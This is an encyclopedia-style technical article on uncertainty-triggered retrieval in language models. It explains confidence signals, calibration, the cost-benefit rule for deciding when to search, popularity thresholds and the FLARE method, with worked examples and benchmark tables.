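# Uncertainty-triggered retrieval in language model generation

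## Retrieval, generation and model confidence

Uncertainty-triggered retrieval is a technique in which a language model system searches for documents only when some signal suggests that the model is uncertain about what it will write next. The signal is usually a measure of the model's confidence, and the rule for deciding when to search based on that signal is called the trigger. The technique is a form of retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a language model draws on documents from a search while writing. Many RAG systems instead search on a fixed schedule, most often once per question.

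*Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* by Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) introduced the term "retrieval-augmented generation". They connected a language model with 400 million parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) to a searchable index of Wikipedia, split into 21 million passages. An operator can update the index without retraining the model, and a reader can look up the passages behind an answer. However, every search takes time, and every retrieved document lengthens the model's input. *From Lookups to Lessons* (2026) proposes training retrieved facts into a model's parameters, partly to avoid the storage and running costs of retrieval.

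### Writing one token at a time

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the program running it picks one. The text so far, with the new token at its end, is then the input for the next step. Ram, Levine and colleagues (2023), in *In-Context Retrieval-Augmented Language Models*, write the probability of a whole text as the product of these steps:

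p(x₁, …, xₙ) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × … × p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Each factor is a token probability. A low one means that the model put most of its probability on some other continuation. Entropy measures how widely the probability spreads over all the candidates at one step:

H = −Σ p(v) log₂ p(v), with the sum running over every token v in the vocabulary

Suppose the text so far is "The capital of Australia is" and the vocabulary contains only the tokens Canberra, Sydney and Melbourne. If their probabilities are 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02, the entropy is 0.14 + 0.29 + 0.11 = 0.54 bits. If they are 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, it rises to 1.56 bits, just under the three-token maximum of 1.58. Two distributions can have the same top-token probability but different entropy. Probabilities of 0.50, 0.50 and 0 give 1 bit, while 0.50, 0.25 and 0.25 give 1.5 bits. Real vocabularies are much larger, and one with 128,000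 tokens has a maximum entropy of about 17 bits.

Both quantities measure uncertainty about wording, whereas a retrieval trigger should respond to uncertainty about the answer. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, point out that "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" are the same answer. A model that splits its probability among the three has high entropy at the first token, even though all three name the same city. Methods based on token probabilities also do not suit proprietary models, as the survey *Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models* (2024) notes.

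### How documents reach the model

A retriever takes a query and returns a ranked list of passages. Some retrievers match words, and the standard one is BM25, which appears throughout this literature. Others, called dense retrievers, compare numerical representations of the query and the passage. BM25 is old and simple, but it beat three dense retrievers in experiments by Ram and colleagues.

The most common way to give the model retrieved passages is to put them before the existing text. *Active Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2023), which introduced the confidence-triggered method FLARE, puts a heading for search results first, then the numbered documents, then the user's question. The model itself doesn't change. The documents affect the output only by shifting the token probabilities, which now depend on the documents as well as the preceding text. The effect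 can be large. Ram and colleagues found that a model with 6.7 billion parameters predicted text as well with retrieval as a model from the same family ten times its size did without it.

*Dynamic and Parametric Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Su, Ai and colleagues, 2025) describes several drawbacks of pasting retrieved documents into the prompt. Long inputs take more compute to process and make it harder for the model to pick out the relevant passage. The model may also fail to follow a document that conflicts with the knowledge stored in its weights.

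### Stored knowledge and its boundary

Stored knowledge is what a model can state from its trained weights alone, without documents. Lewis and colleagues observed a model using it within a single sentence. When their system wrote the title "The Sun Also Rises", one retrieved document strongly influenced the start of the title, but that influence flattened out after the first token. They then gave the language model the opening "The Sun" without any documents, and it completed the title. A model therefore needs retrieved documents for only some tokens in a sentence, which makes selective searching plausible.

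The knowledge boundary is the line between questions a model answers correctly from stored knowledge and those it does not. *Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models* treats a piece of knowledge as a set of question-and-answer pairs, one for each way of asking, and counts a pair as passed when the model gives the right answer a probability above some cut-off ε. A fact is safely inside the boundary if it passes under every tested wording, and missing from the weights if it fails under every possible wording. Other facts pass under one wording and fail under another. A wrong answer about one of these does not prove that the model lacks the fact, and rephrasing the question might work as well as a search. Since nobody can test every wording, any measured boundary is an approximation.

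Some researchers, such as Wang and Lu (2026) in *Knowledge Boundary Discovery for Large Language Models*, define a model's knowledge boundary by which questions it can confidently answer. This boundary matches one based on correctness only if confidence follows correctness. The survey cites several studies in which models performed poorly on unfamiliar topics while remaining highly confident, so any method that uses confidence as a measure of knowledge can misjudge what a model knows.

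### Test sets and scores

Researchers mostly judge these systems on collections of questions with known answers. Seven of them come up again and again:

- Natural Questions consists of factual questions that arose naturally, with answers in Wikipedia; its open version has about 91,000 questions and an average answer of 2.2 words, by the count of Stelmakh, Luan and colleagues (2022) in *ASQA*.
- TriviaQA has 95,000 question-and-answer pairs by trivia enthusiasts, which Joshi, Choi and colleagues (2017), in *TriviaQA*, matched with evidence documents.
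- SQuAD, from Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *SQuAD*, has 107,785 questions that paid workers wrote about Wikipedia paragraphs, each with an answer that is a stretch of the paragraph.
- HotpotQA, from Yang, Qi and colleagues (2018), in *HotpotQA*, has 113,000 questions meant to require more than one Wikipedia document.
- 2WikiMultihopQA, which *Constructing A Multi-hop QA Dataset for Comprehensive Evaluation of Reasoning Steps* (2020) introduced, combines Wikipedia text with structured data; *ConRAG* (2026) puts its size at 192,606 questions.
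- MuSiQue, from Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2021), in *MuSiQue*, has about 25,000 questions that chain two to four facts, such as "Who succeeded the first President of Namibia?"
- ASQA has 6,316 ambiguous questions that call for a paragraph in reply; Stelmakh and colleagues give the example of who ruled France in 1830, a year with two rulers.

HotpotQA, 2WikiMultihopQA and MuSiQue contain multi-hop questions, which are meant to require combining two or more facts, but the datasets differ in how strictly they enforce this. Trivedi and colleagues cite a HotpotQA question about a famous satirical novel by the author of *Armageddon in Retrospect*. The reader is supposed to identify Kurt Vonnegut first, but only one person in the accompanying paragraphs is known for a satirical novel, so the first step is unnecessary. If a model gets each step right with probability 0.8, working through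 all four steps of a question succeeds about 41% of the time (0.8⁴), whereas a shortcut to the last step does not get harder as steps are added. MuSiQue filters out questions with such shortcuts, so a gain on it is better evidence that a system found and connected several facts. However, the Vonnegut shortcut relies on a short list of supplied paragraphs and probably matters less when a system has to search all of Wikipedia.

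Most evaluations of short answers use two scores, exact match and F1, as Rajpurkar and colleagues defined them. Exact match is the percentage of answers identical to an accepted answer, ignoring punctuation and articles. F1 gives partial credit for shared words. Precision (P) is the share of the system's words that appear in the accepted answer, recall (R) is the share of the accepted answer's words that the system produced, and F1 is 2PR/(P + R). If the accepted answer is "movement of the monsoon trough" and the system gives "monsoon trough", exact match is 0. Precision is 1, recall is 2 out of 4 (ignoring the article), and F1 is 0.67. People scored 77.0% on exact match and 86.8% on F1 on SQuAD, mostly because of harmless differences like this one, so a gap of a few points in exact match can be due to phrasing.

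Early exact-match results clearly favored retrieval. Lewis and colleagues' retrieval system scored 44.5% on Natural Questions, compared with 34.5% for an 11-billion-parameter model that answered from stored knowledge. When none of the retrieved documents contained the answer, the retrieval system still answered 11.8% of questions correctly.

### Searching on a fixed schedule

The simplest schedule is never to search. The next simplest is to search once before writing begins, with the user's question as the query. One search is often enough for a short factual question, because the question names what has to be looked up.

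That assumption fails for longer answers. *Interleaving Retrieval with Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Knowledge-Intensive Multi-Step Questions* (Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2022) uses the question "In what country was Lost Gravity manufactured?" A search on the question brings up the Wikipedia article on Lost Gravity, a roller coaster, but the article does not give the country. The system must first work out that Mack Rides manufactured it and then search for that company, which the question does not name. Open-ended writing has the same problem in a milder form. In an example from Jiang and colleagues, a summary of Joe Biden's life may need his education history in one paragraph and the date of a campaign announcement in another, and a search on his name may bring up neither.

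One remedy is to search every n tokens. RETRO, the model that Borgeaud, Mensch and colleagues (2021) describe in *Improving language models by retrieving from trillions of tokens*, divides text into chunks of 64 tokens and uses each finished chunk to retrieve material for the next. It processes that material through extra network layers, so it needs special training. Ram and colleagues used no extra layers and recommended searching every 4 tokens, with the last 32 tokens as the query. In their tests, more frequent searches improved text prediction but required more computation, both for the searches themselves and because the model has to reprocess the rest of the input whenever the documents at the front change.

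The other remedy is to retrieve after each sentence, as in IRCoT (Trivedi et al., 2022). The model writes one sentence of reasoning, the system uses that sentence as a search query, and the model writes the next sentence with the new paragraphs added to those already retrieved. The loop ends when the model states an answer or after eight steps.

Jiang and colleagues ran all four schedules on one model, text-davinci-003 from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 series. They built their own versions of the repeated schedules, so the scores below are not those of the original systems. StrategyQA is a set of yes-or-no questions such as "Would a pear sink in water?"

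| Schedule | 2WikiMultihopQA, exact match | 2WikiMultihopQA, F1 | StrategyQA, exact match | ASQA, exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 28.2 | 36.8 | 72.9 | 33.8 |
| Once, at the start | 39.4 | 48.8 | 68.6 | 40.0 |
| Every 16 tokens | 43.2 | 52.3 | 71.2 | 39.9 |
| Every sentence | 39.0 | 49.2 | 71.0 | 39.9 |

No search schedule was best on every dataset. On StrategyQA, every kind of search did worse than no search, although the largest drop was about ten answers out of 229. On ASQA, the first search produced the whole gain and later ones added nothing. These results are from 2023 and the model has long been superseded, but this pattern led researchers to look for triggers for retrieval.

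Sentence-by-sentence search performed poorly on 2WikiMultihopQA. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the previous sentence is often about a different person or relation from the next one, which makes it a poor query. Yet Trivedi and colleagues (2022), using a different GPT-3 model, had reported a gain of 13.2 F1 points over a single search on the same test set. Their system kept up to 15 paragraphs and gave them all to a separate answering step, whereas the later reimplementation discarded the old documents at each search and worked from two at a time. This difference may well account for much of the disagreement, and it means that comparisons of when to search also depend on how each system handles the documents it retrieves.

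Trivedi and colleagues (2022) also found that better retrieval did not improve GPT-3's answers on IIRC, another multi-step test set. Their method found 21 points more of the relevant paragraphs than a single search did, but the model scored about as well with no documents at all. They concluded that it probably held the relevant facts already.

### Calibration and discrimination

A trigger can avoid such wasted searches only if its signal separates the model's correct answers from its incorrect ones. There are two ways to measure how well a signal does this, and they can give completely different results.

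Calibration is how closely a model's stated confidence matches the share of answers it gets right at that confidence. When a well-calibrated model gives answers with confidence 0.8, 80% of them are correct. The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE), where zero is perfect. ECE groups answers into bins by confidence and averages the gap between mean confidence and accuracy across the bins, weighting each bin by the number of answers in it.

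Discrimination is how well the confidence signal ranks correct answers above incorrect ones, regardless of its absolute values. The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which equals the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Suppose a model answers eight questions. Four answers are right, with confidences of 0.98, 0.97, 0.96 and 0.93, and four are wrong, with confidences of 0.95, 0.89, 0.87 and 0.85. With bins 0.1 wide, the five answers above 0.9 have an average confidence of 0.958 and an accuracy of 0.80, and the three below have an average confidence of 0.87 and an accuracy of zero. The ECE is (5/8 × 0.158) + (3/8 × 0.87) = 0.425, which is very poor. But the right answer has the higher confidence in 15 of the 16 possible pairs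 of a right and a wrong answer, so the AUROC is 0.94.

If the signal were instead 0.50 for every answer, its ECE would be zero, because half the answers are right. Its AUROC would be 0.5, making it useless for picking out errors. Lin and colleagues make the general point that a constant guess at the average accuracy is perfectly calibrated but gives no information about which answers to doubt.

The overconfident signal is a much better trigger than the other, provided the operator carefully sets the threshold, the confidence below which the trigger fires. At 0.50, it would never fire. At 0.91, it starts a search for three of the four wrong answers and none of the right ones. Raising the threshold to 0.955 catches the last error too, but adds one search for an answer that was already right. To find these values, the operator needs a batch of questions with known answers. Poor calibration becomes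 a problem when the operator reuses the threshold for another model or subject without such a batch, because a confidence of 0.91 may then correspond to a very different chance of being right.

Both measures can mislead. Lin and colleagues report that changing the number or type of bins can alter ECE enough to reorder the methods being compared. Output length can distort AUROC. A score that sums the model's uncertainty over a whole output grows with length, so if long outputs are also wrong more often, the score can seem to detect errors when it is mostly measuring length. A trigger based on the least probable token in a sentence may have the same problem, since a longer sentence is more likely to contain an improbable token.

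## What a decision to search has to predict

A search trigger should predict the retrieval benefit, which is the quality of the answer with retrieved documents minus its quality without them. A high AUROC is not enough, because a wrong answer justifies a search only if the documents would correct it. *When Should Active RAG Retrieve?* (Qian, Liu et al., 2026) scores the benefit as +1 when documents turn a wrong answer into a right one, −1 when they do the reverse, and 0 when they don't change whether the answer is right.

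Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *To Call or Not to Call*, distinguish a model's need for help from the benefit of getting it. Need depends only on the model and the task, while benefit also depends on what the search returns and how well the model uses it. Need limits benefit, since a perfect answer cannot improve, but a model that needs help may still not benefit from searching. Wu, Lee and colleagues asked the open model GPT-OSS-120B to describe 500 entities from real chat logs, and a second language model scored the facts in each reply. Without web search, 350 replies fell short of a high score. Searching moved only 44% of those replies into a higher scoring band.

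The benefit of searching can change while the model's knowledge stays the same. Qian and colleagues gave 500 HotpotQA questions to Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model from 2024, which got 13.6% right unaided. It got 43.6% right when it searched the short list of paragraphs supplied with each question, and 34.6% when it searched a shared pool of 66,635 paragraphs. A confidence score taken from the unaided answers would have been the same in both cases.

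The same searches can also help one model and do almost nothing for another. *Assessing Language Models for Scientific Applications* (2026) tested two models on 250 questions from its nuclear fusion case study. Retrieval raised Gemma 4's score from 34.7% to about 49%, but raised GPT-5.4's only from 63.2% to about 64%, even though GPT-5.4 still had plenty of room to improve.

### The cost-benefit rule

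A system should search when the benefit it can expect, given the signal, exceeds the cost:

E[B | s] > c

Here B is the retrieval benefit, s is the signal and c is the penalty for searching, in the same units as answer quality. *Beyond Self-Knowledge* (Sah, Zhang and Lian, 2026) states the rule in nearly this form.

To set c, the operator has to decide how much a correct answer is worth. *SearchHorizonBench* (Ning, Li and Kong, 2026) uses the example of a model that costs $1 per million tokens and an operator who values each additional correct answer at 20 cents. On 400 multi-hop questions, letting a DeepSeek model search raised its accuracy from 69.38% to 73.56% and its average token use from 1,069 to 6,829. At those prices, the extra tokens cost about 0.58 cents per question and the extra accuracy is worth about 0.84 cents, so searching every time is worthwhile. It would lose money if a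 correct answer were worth only 10 cents.

Obtaining the signal also uses tokens. With one trigger that Ning and colleagues tested, the model answered each question twice without searching, then searched only if the answers differed. Skipping searches saved 3,451 tokens per question, but the two trial answers used 2,210, and accuracy was 1.87 points lower than when the model always searched. At 20 cents per correct answer, the trigger was worse value than always searching.

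Most triggers in this literature do not estimate E[B | s] at all. They search when confidence falls below a threshold. Sah and colleagues give the condition under which this approximates the rule: the expected benefit has to fall as confidence rises. It helps to write that benefit as the difference between two accuracies:

E[B | s] = r(s) − a(s)

where a(s) is the model's unaided accuracy at confidence s and r(s) is its accuracy with documents on the same questions. Good discrimination makes a(s) rise with confidence. The threshold also needs r(s) to rise more slowly than a(s), and nothing about the model's confidence guarantees that. The questions a model finds hardest may be the ones for which the retriever finds nothing useful.

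Suppose documents raise accuracy from 10% to 15% on the least confident answers and from 50% to 75% on the moderately confident ones, and leave it at 95% on the most confident. If a search is worthwhile only when it raises accuracy by more than 10 points, the best policy is to search only for the middle group. A rule that searches whenever confidence is below a threshold can't do this, because any threshold high enough to include the middle group also includes the least confident one.

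Moskvoretskii, Lysyuk and colleagues (2025) found a similar result in *Adaptive Retrieval without Self-Knowledge?*, which tested Llama 3.1 8B, a 2024 model, on 500 MuSiQue questions. The model got 10.6% right without searching and 10.0% with one search per question. The five uncertainty triggers they studied most closely fired on practically every question. This reasonably reflected how little the model knew, but accuracy stayed at about 10%. Nearly all of these searches were needless because they could not improve the answer.

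The usual test of a trigger's signal measures how well it predicts which questions the model will answer incorrectly without searching. Predicting an error counts just as much when no search would fix it. Moskvoretskii and colleagues ranked 27 uncertainty measures by their AUROC on this test and again by the accuracy of the final answers. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.65.

### A worked example

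Take 100 invented questions, sorted by whether the model gets them right with and without documents:

| | Right with documents | Wrong with documents |
|---|---|---|
| **Right without documents** | 45 | 8 |
| **Wrong without documents** | 22 | 25 |

A system that never searches scores 45 + 8 = 53, and one that always searches scores 45 + 22 = 67. A system that chose perfectly, searching only when documents would correct the answer, would score 45 + 8 + 22 = 75 with 22 searches.

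Now add a trigger that fires on 70% of the 47 questions the model gets wrong unaided and on 30% of the 53 it gets right. It makes about 33 + 16 = 49 searches. To work out its score, assume that within each of these two groups, firing has nothing to do with whether documents help. The trigger then avoids 70% of the 8 harmful searches and makes 70% of the 22 useful ones:

45 + (0.7 × 8) + (0.7 × 22) = 45 + 5.6 + 15.4 = 66

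The trigger scores one point below always searching, with about half the searches. It loses 6.6 answers to missed retrieval, where a search would have corrected the answer but none took place, and gains only 5.6 by avoiding harmful searches. To beat always searching at the same 30% false-alarm rate, it would have to miss fewer than 5.6 of the 22 correctable answers, which means catching about 75% of the model's errors.

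A mediocre trigger therefore saves searches more easily than it raises accuracy, because in this example a search changes nothing on 70 questions and does harm on only 8. Whether the saving is worth losing a point of accuracy depends on c, the fraction of a correct answer we would give up to avoid one search. If c is below about 0.02, always searching is the best of the three policies. If c is above about 0.27, never searching is best. Between those values, using the trigger is best.

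The score depends heavily on the assumption about which errors the trigger fires on. A trigger that catches 70% of the errors fires on about 33 of the 47. If those include all 22 correctable errors, the score rises to 72.6. If they include all 25 uncorrectable errors, only about 8 of the 33 are correctable, and the score drops to 58.5. The hit rate and the false-alarm rate are the same in both cases, so a test that measures only error detection could not distinguish them.

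### What a perfect chooser can show

Researchers usually call a perfect chooser between searching and not searching an oracle. To find its score, they run the system on every question both ways and keep the better result. No real system can do this, since it would need to know the outcome of a search before making it, but the score is the upper limit for any trigger that picks between the same two outputs.

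Choosing well when to search often looks like it could raise scores substantially. In the entity test by Wu and colleagues, GPT-5.5 scored 0.85 without web search and 0.86 when it searched every time. Taking the better of the two results for each question gave 0.94, with searches on 39% of the questions. When the model decided for itself, it searched on 32% and scored 0.85, no better than never searching.

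Some of that gap is probably luck. Suppose a model has an even chance of getting each question right, with or without documents, and the two attempts are independent. Both fixed policies then score 50, but at least one of the two attempts is right 75% of the time, so the perfect chooser scores 75 even though searching makes no difference. This test used random sampling for GPT-5.5, so its two scores on a question could differ by chance.

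Ning and colleagues guarded against this by running each question repeatedly. They used two runs with search and two without to choose the better option for that question, then scored the choice on separate runs. With no penalty for searching, this selector scored 0.36 points lower than always searching, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. With their reference penalty for each search, it scored 2.49 points higher than the better fixed policy, mainly because it skipped searches with little to gain. Two runs give a noisy estimate of the benefit, so a perfect estimate might have raised accuracy as well. But the selector used graded answers to the same question it was deciding about, and predictors without such answers explained less than 2% of the variation in benefit.

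### Popularity as a trigger

In *When Not to Trust Language Models*, Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022) gave an early demonstration that selective searching could beat constant searching. They based the decision to search on the popularity of the question's subject rather than the model's confidence, and measured popularity by the monthly page views of the subject's Wikipedia article. They built PopQA, a dataset of 14,000 questions covering 16 types of relationship, by turning facts from Wikidata into questions such as "Who was the director of [film]?"

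They tested ten models: four from the OPT family, four from the GPT-Neo family, and two versions of GPT-3, davinci-002 and davinci-003. Each answered with and without the best-matching Wikipedia paragraph. Without the paragraph, davinci-003 got 35% right overall but only 19% of the 4,000 questions about the least popular subjects. A model with 6 billion parameters got about 15% of those right, so greater size had helped mostly with popular subjects.

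Retrieval clearly helped on rare subjects, but on popular ones the models did as well or better without it. A popularity threshold depends on this pattern, in which accuracy without retrieval rises faster with popularity than accuracy with it. The pattern did not hold for every type of relationship. Models could often guess a subject's country from its name, however obscure the subject was. The researchers therefore chose a separate popularity threshold for each relationship type, using questions set aside for the purpose.

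The best combination, with davinci-003, reached 46.5%, 5.3 points above the best method that treated all questions alike. It used retrieved text for questions about less popular subjects and had the model write its own background passage before answering the rest. The threshold also cut the cost of using GPT-3 by about half. Models below 10 billion parameters gained little because retrieval almost always beat their stored knowledge, so the best threshold had them search nearly every time.

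Mallen and colleagues also published the four groups for davinci-003 with and without retrieved text. The table compares them with the invented example and with two results from Qian and colleagues, whose groups can be calculated from the accuracy, help and harm rates they report. The last column uses the earlier calculation to give the share of unaided errors a trigger must catch to beat searching every time, if it also fires on 30% of the questions the model gets right.

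| Test | Right both ways | Only without | Only with | Neither | Unaided errors that documents correct | Catch rate needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 45% | 8% | 22% | 25% | 47% | 75% |
| PopQA, davinci-003 (Mallen and colleagues) | 24% | 10% | 17% | 49% | 26% | 59% |
| HotpotQA, Qwen2.5-1.5B (Qian and colleagues) | 11% | 4% | 32% | 53% | 38% | 91% |
| 2WikiMultihopQA, Qwen2.5-1.5B (Qian and colleagues) | 12% | 9% | 16% | 63% | 20% | 61% |

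In all three real tests, documents corrected well under half of the model's errors. PopQA also favored selective retrieval, because retrieval turned 10 right answers wrong for every 17 errors it corrected. The retrieved paragraph contained the right answer for only 14% of the questions where retrieval did harm, compared with 88% where it helped. A better retriever, or more than one paragraph, would probably have reduced the harm and therefore the threshold's advantage. HotpotQA was much less favorable to selective retrieval. When Qian and colleagues limited searches to exactly half the HotpotQA questions, their best trigger reached 32.7%, compared with 27.9% for random choice and 43.4% for searching every time.

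Maekawa and colleagues (2024) refined the popularity measure in *Retrieval Helps or Hurts?*, which found that recall depends on how common the combination of subject and relationship is. Larger models often remembered commonly discussed facts about obscure subjects, so a threshold on the subject's popularity would trigger needless searches for those facts. A model can also have trouble recalling a fact that was in its training data. *To Memorize or to Retrieve* (2026) found that, in models with 0.7 to 3 billion parameters, 72% to 92% of the typical gain from retrieval could be obtained from documents the model had already seen in training.

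All ten models in the PopQA experiment are long obsolete, and the evidence that searching does overall harm is weaker for current models. In July 2026, Sah and colleagues compared never searching with always searching for GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 on six question sets. Always searching significantly improved the F1 score in 11 of the 18 combinations of model and question set, and significantly lowered it in none. The results closest to the old pattern were on TriviaQA, the set all three models answered best unaided. Searching lowered Gemini's F1 there from 0.756 to 0.742 and Claude's from 0.606 to 0.599, but both drops could be due to chance.

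## Searching when a drafted sentence contains an unlikely word

FLARE (Forward-Looking Active Retrieval), a 2023 method from Jiang and colleagues, checks at every sentence whether a search is needed, whereas a popularity threshold is applied once per question, before the model has written anything. The model first drafts each sentence from stored knowledge. If the draft contains a token to which the model assigned a low probability, the system searches for documents on the draft's subject and has the model rewrite the sentence. FLARE needs no extra training, but it works only with models whose token probabilities are available.

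### The drafting loop

FLARE starts with an ordinary search on the user's question and uses the results to write the first sentence. For each later sentence it goes through these steps:

1. The model writes 64 tokens, given the question and the answer so far but no documents. The system keeps the first sentence as a draft and throws away the rest.
2. The system compares the probability of every token in the draft with a threshold θ.
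3. If no token falls below θ, the draft becomes the next sentence of the answer, and the system returns to step 1.
4. If any token does fall below θ, the system turns the draft into a search query and retrieves documents.
5. The model writes the sentence again with the documents placed before the question. The new version becomes the next sentence, and the system returns to step 1.

In symbols, let x be the user's question, y the answer so far, ŝ the draft and D the retrieved documents:

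ŝ = LM(x, y)

next sentence = ŝ, if every token in ŝ has probability ≥ θ

next sentence = LM(D, x, y), otherwise

FLARE searches when the probability of the least likely token in a drafted sentence is below the threshold θ, whether that token is a name, a date or an unusual verb. At θ = 0 it never searches after the first sentence, and at θ = 1 it searches for every sentence. FLARE does not check the rewritten sentence, so an error that survives the rewrite stays in the answer and later drafts build on it.

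### Turning a draft into a query

A draft makes a useful query because it shows what the model is about to write, which the user's question may not mention. But the draft can be wrong. In an example from Jiang and colleagues, the model drafts "Joe Biden attended the University of Pennsylvania", but he attended the University of Delaware. BM25, the retriever in most of their tests, matches words, so when the whole draft is the query, it ranks passages that mention Pennsylvania higher. The model then rewrites the sentence using documents about the wrong university, which may make it more likely to repeat the error.

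FLARE has two ways to keep doubtful words out of the query. One is masking, which deletes every token with a probability below a second threshold, β. If every token in "the University of Pennsylvania" falls below β, the query becomes "Joe Biden attended". This removes the wrong university, but because the query now mentions no university at all, it could just as well match a page about a summit Biden attended.

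Alternatively, the system can search with a generated question. It gives another model, gpt-3.5-turbo, the text so far and the doubtful phrase, and prompts it to write a question that the phrase would answer. Here that might be "Which university did Joe Biden attend?", which stays on the topic without including the guess. If a draft has several doubtful phrases, the system searches once for each question and interleaves the results into one list.

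Neither method removes an error that the model wrote with reasonable confidence. For 2WikiMultihopQA, the researchers set θ to 0.8 and β to 0.4. A draft whose least probable token has a probability of 0.6 therefore triggers a search, but masking deletes nothing, so the query is the whole draft, including any errors. *Self-Augmenting Retrieval for Diffusion Language Models* (2026) points out that because the model writes its draft from left to right, one early error can lead to others and send the search to irrelevant documents. If the Biden draft had continued with "in Philadelphia", the model would probably have given "Philadelphia" a high probability, because the University of Pennsylvania is there. The query would then still contain the wrong city after masking removed the wrong university.

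Masking helped a little. On 500 questions from 2WikiMultihopQA, exact match was 48.8% with no masking, 49.8% at β = 0.2, 51.0% at β = 0.4 and 50.6% at β = 0.6. The best setting answered 11 more questions correctly than no masking. Generated questions did about as well as masking on the two tasks where Jiang and colleagues compared them, so the extra model calls brought no clear improvement.

### Prompting the model to write search calls

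Jiang and colleagues also tried a version of FLARE without a probability threshold, in which the model writes its own search calls. The prompt first shows examples of text with search calls, such as "Red is for [Search(Ghana flag red meaning)] the blood of martyrs". It then shows examples of the task and tells the model to write search calls while doing it. When the model writes a call, the system interrupts it, runs the search, puts the retrieved documents before the question and lets the model continue.

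The model made too few search calls, so the researchers added 2.0 to the logit (the raw score that the model converts into a probability) of the opening bracket that starts a call. This multiplies the odds of a bracket by about 7.4. Too many calls disrupted the answer, so the system also deleted each call after using it and blocked the bracket for the next few tokens. Even so, this version reached only 42.4% on 2WikiMultihopQA, slightly less than searching every 16 tokens. It relied entirely on prompting, and a model trained to make search calls might time them much better.

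### Results on text-davinci-003

In the original 2023 tests, Jiang and colleagues compared FLARE with the fixed schedules described earlier, on at most 500 examples per dataset. The datasets were 2WikiMultihopQA, StrategyQA, ASQA, a version of ASQA with a hint about what makes each question ambiguous, and WikiAsp, which asks for a summary of a topic under given headings. For WikiAsp, the system searched the web through Bing, and the researchers excluded Wikipedia and several related sites so that it could not find the answer there. UniEval automatically scores factual consistency.

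| Dataset and score | No search | One search | Best fixed schedule with repeated searches | FLARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2WikiMultihopQA, exact match | 28.2 | 39.4 | 43.2 | 51.0 |
| StrategyQA, exact match | 72.9 | 68.6 | 71.2 | 77.3 |
| ASQA, exact match | 33.8 | 40.0 | 39.9 | 41.3 |
| ASQA with hint, exact match | 40.1 | 43.2 | 44.7 | 46.2 |
| WikiAsp, UniEval | 47.1 | 52.4 | 52.6 | 53.4 |

Question decomposition came closest to FLARE on 2WikiMultihopQA, scoring 47.8. In that method, hand-written examples show the model how to generate follow-up questions, such as "How old was Theodor Haecker when he died?", and each one triggers a search. FLARE scored 3.2 points higher, a difference of 16 questions out of 500, and its examples did not need hand-written follow-up questions.

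FLARE's gains were smaller on the other datasets. On StrategyQA, it was the only retrieval method that did better than not searching, by about ten answers out of 229. It scored 1.3 points higher than a single search on ASQA and 0.8 points higher than the best fixed schedule on WikiAsp. Jiang and colleagues say the gains differ because a two-step question has a definite answer that keeps the model on topic, while open-ended writing is harder to produce and to score.

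"Active Retrieval Augmented Generation" also reports that FLARE brought no significant gain on two datasets, Wizard of Wikipedia and ELI5. Wizard of Wikipedia contains conversations with replies of about 20 tokens, which may be too short to need several separate facts. ELI5 asks for in-depth answers to open-ended questions. A single search didn't significantly help on ELI5 either, and it is hard to tell from ELI5 scores whether an answer used the retrieved documents.

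The researchers chose the threshold for each task on separate development questions. With the same model, they settled on θ = 0.8 for 2WikiMultihopQA, ASQA and WikiAsp, but 0.4 for StrategyQA. Later comparisons on other models were less favorable to FLARE.

### How much the trigger contributed

FLARE differs from sentence-by-sentence searching in when it searches and what it searches for. To isolate the effect of the query, Jiang and colleagues had the system search for every sentence, using either the previous sentence or a draft of the next one as the query. Using the draft raised exact match from 39.0% to 48.8% on 2WikiMultihopQA and by 3.4 points on ASQA with hints.

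The full method scored 51.0% on 2WikiMultihopQA, 12.0 points more than searching with the previous sentence. Searching with the draft instead accounts for 9.8 of those points, and masking may account for the rest. FLARE without masking scored 48.8%, the same as the system that searched for every sentence, and its F1, precision and recall were also identical. Unless the researchers reported the same run twice, skipping searches made no difference to accuracy. FLARE's best-known result is therefore mostly evidence for searching with a draft, and only weak evidence that token probabilities show when to search.

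The choice of query also mattered in the system that searched every 16 tokens. Using the last 16 tokens as the query gave 43.2%, and using the last 32 gave 43.6%. Using everything written so far gave only 39.0%, presumably because most of the earlier text was about something else.

Jiang and colleagues tested the trigger more directly by varying θ from 0 to 1 and recording how often the system searched. On 2WikiMultihopQA, accuracy leveled off once the system searched for about 60% of sentences, so searching for the other 40%, where the model was most confident, was unnecessary. The trigger could save those searches, but it couldn't raise accuracy above that of searching every time. On StrategyQA, accuracy fell once the system searched for more than 50% of sentences, so searching when the model was most confident made the results worse. This fits the earlier result that a single search at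 the start did worse on StrategyQA than no search. They found that searching for 40% to 80% of sentences usually worked well.

These curves are the original work's best evidence that the signal carries useful information. The evidence would be stronger with a comparison to a system that ran searches for the same number of sentences, chosen at random. Several sentences in an answer often depend on the same fact, so accuracy might level off before the system searches for 100% of sentences, even if it chose them arbitrarily.

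### What redrafting costs

With the chosen thresholds, FLARE searched for 30% to 60% of sentences on average, depending on the task, but the drafts add work. For an answer of ten sentences with 25 tokens each, the model writes 640 tokens of drafts to obtain 250 tokens of text, and every search adds a rewrite. *Predictive Prefetching for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) notes that the system has to produce the low-confidence draft before it can start searching. The user therefore waits for the draft, the search and the rewrite in turn.

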